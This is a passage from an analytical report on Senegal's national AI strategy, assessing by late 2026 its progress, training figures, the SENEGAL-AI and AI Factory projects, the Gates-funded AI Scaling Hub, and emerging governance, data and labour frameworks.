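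The new ministry may also have used a strict definition of "finished". Under SN2025, Sénégal Numérique SA had announced that 34 of 970 administrative procedures were online. The ministry checked them and judged none fully digital, though it left tax, customs and the national school of administration out of that count. A procedure with an online form would fail this test if people still had to go to an office to pay. The ministry's presentation also credits the old government with 4,500 to 6,000 kilometres of optical fibre and working online tax services, which a count of completed projects could easily undervalue.

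In the SenePlus interview, Aissatou Jeanne Ndiaye, the ministry's technology director, did not explain the basis for her figure of 70 percent from September 2023. It might have measured spending, projects already started or average progress. Average progress could fit the later count. If 18 of the 97 items were complete and all had equal weight, the other 79 would have needed to be about 63 percent complete on average to bring the total to 70 percent. That is possible, but it would mean many projects had stalled more than halfway through.

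Both figures came from officials with an interest in the result. Ndiaye was defending her own ministry's work, and the new government needed a reason to replace a strategy only months before its end date. The lower figure is better evidence because it is based on a stated number of projects and reforms, but nobody outside the ministry can check it without a list of the completed ones.

Other evidence also points to slow and uneven progress. Socialnetlink's essay *Sénégal, la « Nouvelle Frontière » numérique* (April 2024) found the digital policy of 2012 to 2023 interesting but its implementation slow. According to international rankings in the New Deal brochure, Senegal rose from 163rd to 143rd in the world for digital government between 2012 and 2023 but fell from 124th to 142nd for the development of information technology.

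Ndiaye had blamed poor coordination, and her successors in government likewise blamed the lack of a single framework to coordinate, monitor and evaluate the work. The AI strategy depended on the same ministries and faced the same weakness. The government also acknowledged to the ITU that the move from SN2025 to the New Deal had interrupted continuity.

### Calls for revision and for capital

In a Socialnetlink editorial in May 2025, Camara called for an urgent revision of the AI strategy to base it on the New Deal and make it serve the main sectors of Sénégal 2050. Most of the content could have stayed, because the two texts share so much. A revision would have had to replace the objective tied to the PSE, settle how a plan ending in 2028 fitted with one ending in 2034, and specify which body was in charge. It could also have given the actions a budget.

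Isidore Diouf, the head of Sénégal Numérique SA, was more worried about investment. After the Paris summit, where France announced €109 billion for AI, he told Socialnetlink that venture capital was "quasi inexistant" (almost non-existent) in Senegal and that this held back African champions. He wanted the state to invest first, followed by banks and large entrepreneurs. His complaint carries weight because he runs a state company and sits on the New Deal's council. His claim was somewhat too broad, since the mobile communications company LAfricaMobile had recently raised money, but that firm already served more than 300 businesses in 26 countries. A new AI company with no customers would find it much harder to attract investors.

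No minister appears to have answered Diouf directly. The closest thing to an official reply is the New Deal's promise of venture capital funds, grants and public aid for start-ups. When it presented the plan, the government set aside 25 billion CFA francs, about €38 million, for a programme to finance the whole digital sector, with the state's investment fund FONSIS among the contributors. It later reported to the ITU that it planned a sovereign digital investment fund with public banks, private firms and Senegalese abroad, although the report's summary describes the fund as already created.

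## How much of the roadmap had been carried out by late 2026

The AI strategy has no official evaluation, according to the OECD entry of April 2026. Any measure of progress therefore has to be reconstructed from press reports, grant records and official statements. It will miss unpublicised work, and it relies heavily on announcements, which governments and donors publish more readily than results.

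On that evidence, much of Senegal's recent AI activity resembles what the roadmap promised, but most of it belongs to other programmes. The main exception is the French embassy's Sen Hub IA. The largest new sum is from the Gates Foundation. *Gates Foundation commits over $10 million to Senegal's tech New Deal* (Njoya and Quenum, 2025) reports that the foundation agreed on 24 September 2025 to give Senegal more than $10 million (about €8.5 million) for the New Deal Technologique. That is nearly as much as the AI roadmap's budget for 2024 and 2025, but only part of the Gates money is for AI.

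| Orientation | Main promise | On the public record by late 2026 | Funder | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 90,000 people trained by 2028; a national AI institute | About 450 planned places; 3,467 education staff with certificates in digital skills or AI; an agreement towards a university AI laboratory | France for the 450 places; not stated for the rest | Sen Hub IA, under the AI strategy; the rest separate |
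| From Lab to Market | Public funding for research and start-ups; a data lake | Plans for start-up grants and a data lake for languages; launch of an AI Scaling Hub | France; Gates Foundation | Sen Hub IA; New Deal |
| Cluster Sénégal IA | A national cluster by the end of 2025 | AI Hub Sénégal, an association with a similar purpose | France, for part of the running costs | Sen Hub IA |
| West African regional AI hub | A regional role for Senegal | Plans for a Senegal AI Factory | Not stated | New Deal |
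| AI is everyone's business | Fairer access; training at every professional level | A minister's proposal for a framework on AI at work | Not stated | Labour ministry |
| AI in full confidence | A governance body, an ethics committee, sandboxes and impact assessments | A workshop for members of parliament; regional ethics guidelines | Not stated | Separate initiatives |

None of these main promises can be shown to be complete. The strategy still had two years to run, so this alone doesn't make it a failure, but the cluster's deadline had passed and training needed to start early to meet its target.

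### Training

At an even pace from 2024, Senegal would have trained 54,000 of its target of 90,000 people by the end of 2026. Sen Hub IA planned places for only 0.5 percent of the full target, and fewer people may have completed a course.

The education ministry has a separate plan to train 105,000 teachers and administrators in digital tools and AI, more people than the AI strategy's entire target. *Digital technology and AI in schools* (Sy, 2026) reported that the ministry held a ceremony in Dakar on 19 February 2026 for staff who had earned certificates. The ministry's partners were FORCE-N, a digital skills programme, and the Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University.

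Of 3,909 candidates, 3,467 passed, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026). Those who passed equal about 3 percent of the 105,000. Candidates could earn a certificate in digital skills, which had a pass rate of 85.3 percent, or one in AI for education, which had a pass rate of 93.1 percent. The bulletin does not give the number of candidates for each, but if every candidate sat one examination, the pass rates imply that about 1,700 took the AI certificate and about 1,600 of them passed. More than half of the successful candidates would then have qualified in general digital skills rather than AI. The ministry planned to extend the programme to the whole country, with more help for beginners and measures to bring in more women.

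Adding the two training targets together would be wrong, as would counting all the teachers towards the 90,000. The AI strategy promised training in data science and AI, whereas the education ministry's plan also covers ordinary digital tools. A teacher who learns to prepare lessons with an AI system might or might not count under the strategy. Some people could also be counted twice, such as an administrator who takes the education ministry's course and then one of the courses that Expertise France runs for public officials.

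A generous count, which includes all 3,467 certificates and every planned place in Sen Hub IA, comes to fewer than 4,000 people. University degrees and private courses would add more, perhaps thousands. But for the total to reach 54,000, they would have to account for more than nine in ten of the people trained, which seems unlikely given that the state itself describes a shortage of specialists.

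The national institute for AI research and training could grow out of a laboratory shared by two universities, but they would need a wider mandate and a budget for that. Université Cheikh Anta Diop (UCAD) signed an agreement with Université Rose Dieng France–Sénégal that covers AI, cybersecurity, connected devices and space technology, and provides for joint courses and exchanges of teachers, researchers and students. In remarks that UCAD published, Mamadou Sarr, who heads Université Rose Dieng, called the signing the first stone of an AI research laboratory, LaRIA.

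### The cluster and the regional hub

It is unclear whether the digital ministry set up Cluster Sénégal IA by the end of 2025. The OECD entry, written four months after that deadline, still gives the date as a plan, but the entry summarises the 2023 text, so this doesn't settle the matter. A ministry note of 9 September 2026, carried by allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), is stronger evidence. In it, the ministry described a future national AI centre that would bring researchers and innovators together and help start-ups move from "idea to product". The ministry would have had less need for such a centre if a working cluster already did this, and the note does not mention one, at least as the press agency APS summarised it.

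AI Hub Sénégal is the nearest substitute for the official cluster, which the evidence does not show to exist. Under the strategy, the cluster was meant to bring investors, companies and public authorities into the same structure, and the association has no power to commit any of them. It can organise training and collect data, but it is poorly placed to coordinate ministries.

Most of the activity on the regional hub has been diplomatic. In July 2026 the digital minister, Samba Diouf, co-chaired a session of the Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva and called for investment in infrastructure and local innovation to narrow digital divides. Senegal then took part in a Tokyo meeting of the HAIP Friends Group, a group of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's initiative on international principles for advanced AI. Both appearances raise Senegal's profile, but a regional hub also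 needs services that people in neighbouring countries use.

### SENEGAL-AI

SENEGAL-AI is a project to run large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, on a computer in Senegal. A computer science and telecommunications laboratory at UCAD's Higher Polytechnic School developed SENEGAL-AI, which relies on Taouey, the national supercomputer. The government described the project in its paper for the ITU, dated 12 August 2026 and submitted for a meeting on 7 October.

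The abstract calls the service "sovereign, multi-tenant and secure". "Multi-tenant" means that several organisations share one installation while the software keeps their data apart, so a ministry and a hospital could query a model on the same machine without seeing each other's documents. "Sovereign" presumably means that neither would have to send those documents to a foreign company. This could make it easier to use AI with medical or tax records, although the 2008 law on personal data would still apply.

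Running an existing model suits a country with little computing power because it takes far less than training a new one. But Taouey is an old machine by the field's standards. A service that civil servants rely on every day has to respond within seconds, so it would compete for capacity with research calculations that can occupy a machine for days.

It is unclear how far work on SENEGAL-AI has progressed. The government calls it an "architecture", which could mean anything from a design to a system in daily use, and the abstract gives no user numbers, cost or model names. The paper also presents SENEGAL-AI as a separate pillar from the AI strategy. Some credit could fairly go to the strategy if Go Taouey, a project France set up to support the roadmap, made the machine easier for the laboratory to use, but the abstract does not mention that project.

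### The Senegal AI Factory

The delegation to Tokyo presented the Senegal AI Factory. *Le Sénégal dévoile sa « Senegal AI Factory » à Tokyo* (Diop, 2026) describes it as the flagship component of a larger programme, Sénégal Digital Factory. The AI Factory aims to develop national capacity in AI, support start-ups, increase applied research and train local talent. These aims are close to the AI strategy's first two orientations, and the hope of making Dakar a leading African platform for AI resembles the fourth.

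When the New Deal launched in early 2025, none of its 12 programmes was devoted to AI. By August 2026, one of them, Priority Programme No. 8, included the Factory. Explicitly including AI in a programme should make it easier to give AI a budget and hold someone responsible for it.

Diop does not mention a data centre, although the industry often uses "AI factory" to mean one that trains and runs models. The delegation discussed computing infrastructure and finance with other countries in Tokyo, so both may still have been open questions. An article of 3 August in allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) refers to the Factory's "launch" but lists what the country still needed for it to succeed: enough computing power, reliable electricity, engineers and data specialists, and suitable regulation. The Factory is best treated as an announcement. The national AI centre in the ministry's September note may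 be the same project under another name.

### The Gates agreement and the AI Scaling Hub

The Gates agreement covers an AI hub, a digital identity for every citizen, and a delivery unit to oversee the state's digital projects. Bill Gates and President Faye had discussed AI in agriculture during the 2024 UN General Assembly, a year before the signing. Planning for the hub was under way by April 2025, when Rwanda's government announced its own agreement with the foundation and mentioned talks about similar hubs in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria (The New Times, *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*).

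The government and the Gates Foundation launched the Senegal AI Scaling Hub in Dakar on 29 October 2026 (Xalima, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). The hub is meant to take AI applications from trials to large-scale use in sectors including health and agriculture. Ba's *Sénégal et Fondation Gates lancent à Dakar un hub pour déployer l'IA* (2026) places it under Sénégal Digital Factory and the New Deal. Researchers, start-ups, companies and students are to work together on tools designed in Senegal, which the government hopes will be used across Africa.

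This addresses a weakness in the earlier projects. Sen Hub IA funds prototypes and gives small grants to start-ups, but a prototype that works in one clinic can easily go no further because nobody pays to install it in many others. The choice of sectors is also more specific than anything in the two summaries of the AI strategy. But launching the agreement did not in itself put any tools into use, and Gabi Adotevi, a programme officer who spoke at the launch, expected its effects to appear gradually over the coming years. Boubacar Roger Thiam, the ministry's director for the digital economy and partnerships, encouraged young and older people to sign up and learn the skills, and said the new jobs would not necessarily be "glamour".

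Ba gives no budget for the hub, but Rwanda's offers a rough comparison. In November 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $7,374,838 over 34 months to the Rwandan hub, which covers maternal health, farming and learning (Gates Foundation, *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2025). A grant of the same size would use up almost three quarters of a $10 million package in Senegal. In July 2026 the foundation also committed $1.5 million over 24 months to Sénégal Numérique SA for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity (Gates Foundation, *Senegal Numérique (SENUM-SA)*, 2026). If that grant comes out of the same package, a hub on the Rwandan scale would leave little more than $1 million for everything else, unless the total is well above $10 million.

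The delivery unit has attracted less attention than the hub but could be as useful. If it tracked projects under the AI roadmap as well as the New Deal and published the results, it would give outsiders the information they lack about the roadmap.

### Rules and oversight bodies

In August 2026 the government still presented its 2023–2028 AI strategy as the basis of its AI governance. Its paper to the ITU lists the strategy first under the AI governance pillar, followed by membership of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence and the Senegalese Internet Governance Forum, which consults different interest groups. The strategy therefore remained a statement of government policy after the change of president.

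The abstract does not mention an AI governance body, a national ethics committee, regulatory sandboxes or impact assessments. Probably none of the four was operating in a form the government thought worth reporting, since a government that wanted to present its approach as a model for other developing countries would have had good reason to include them. The omission is not proof, because a short abstract could have left out a small committee or a pilot sandbox.

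From 16 to 18 September 2026, the National Assembly hosted a regional workshop in Dakar on AI regulation, with members of parliament from Senegal, Benin, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire. Koussa (2026), in *Atelier régional sur l'IA*, reports that Aliou Sène, who chairs the Assembly's digital affairs committee, wanted African parliaments to understand the technology and help write rules suited to the continent. Mbène Faye, a vice-president of the Assembly, spoke of parliament's role in building a legal framework that supports innovation while protecting the general interest. Legislators were still learning about the subject and discussing principles, so new duties for private developers, which need a law, were probably some way off.

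Senegal, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali, Guinea and Benin adopted common guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible AI, according to *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework*, from the research programme AI4D. Niyel, an advocacy organisation supported by AI4D, helped them do so. The guidelines fit the strategy's aim of having rules in line with regional texts. However, guidelines do not normally bind companies, and these would not replace a national committee that could examine a particular system.

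### New frameworks for data and work

On 21 and 22 September 2026, the digital ministry held a workshop to validate a national blueprint on getting value from data. The ministry had worked on it since June with Smart Africa and GIZ, which also supported the national data strategy in 2023. Senegal is one of three pilot countries, with Kenya and Lesotho. Koussa (2026) reports in *Données et IA* that the blueprint should encourage new services based on data and AI, improve public services and make important sectors more competitive.

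According to the headline, Senegal is finalising its roadmap, but the ministry said it would first use the workshop's contributions to refine the text. It is unclear whether the blueprint carries out part of the data strategy or partly replaces it. The ministry ties the blueprint to the Sénégal 2050 agenda. Access to usable data matters more to AI developers than the plan's name, and three years after the data strategy, the ministry was again working out a roadmap.

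The labour ministry entered the field in November. At an employers' workshop on the 12th, its minister, Mamadou Lamine Dianté, proposed that the state, employers and trade unions draw up a national framework for AI at work. As an article on the event in allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) sets out, the framework would have five priorities:

- anticipating changes in jobs and qualifications;
- training workers;
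- protecting workers' rights;
- helping companies and public bodies to adapt;
- using dialogue to share the benefits of the transition.

The proposal would involve unions and employers as well as the digital sector, which gives some substance to the idea that AI is everyone's business. It also covers workers' rights, which neither summary of the AI strategy mentions. But Dianté presented it to the meeting as an idea for reflection, and the article gives no timetable or budget. If the labour ministry pursues it alone, Senegal will have another AI plan to coordinate with those of the digital and education ministries.
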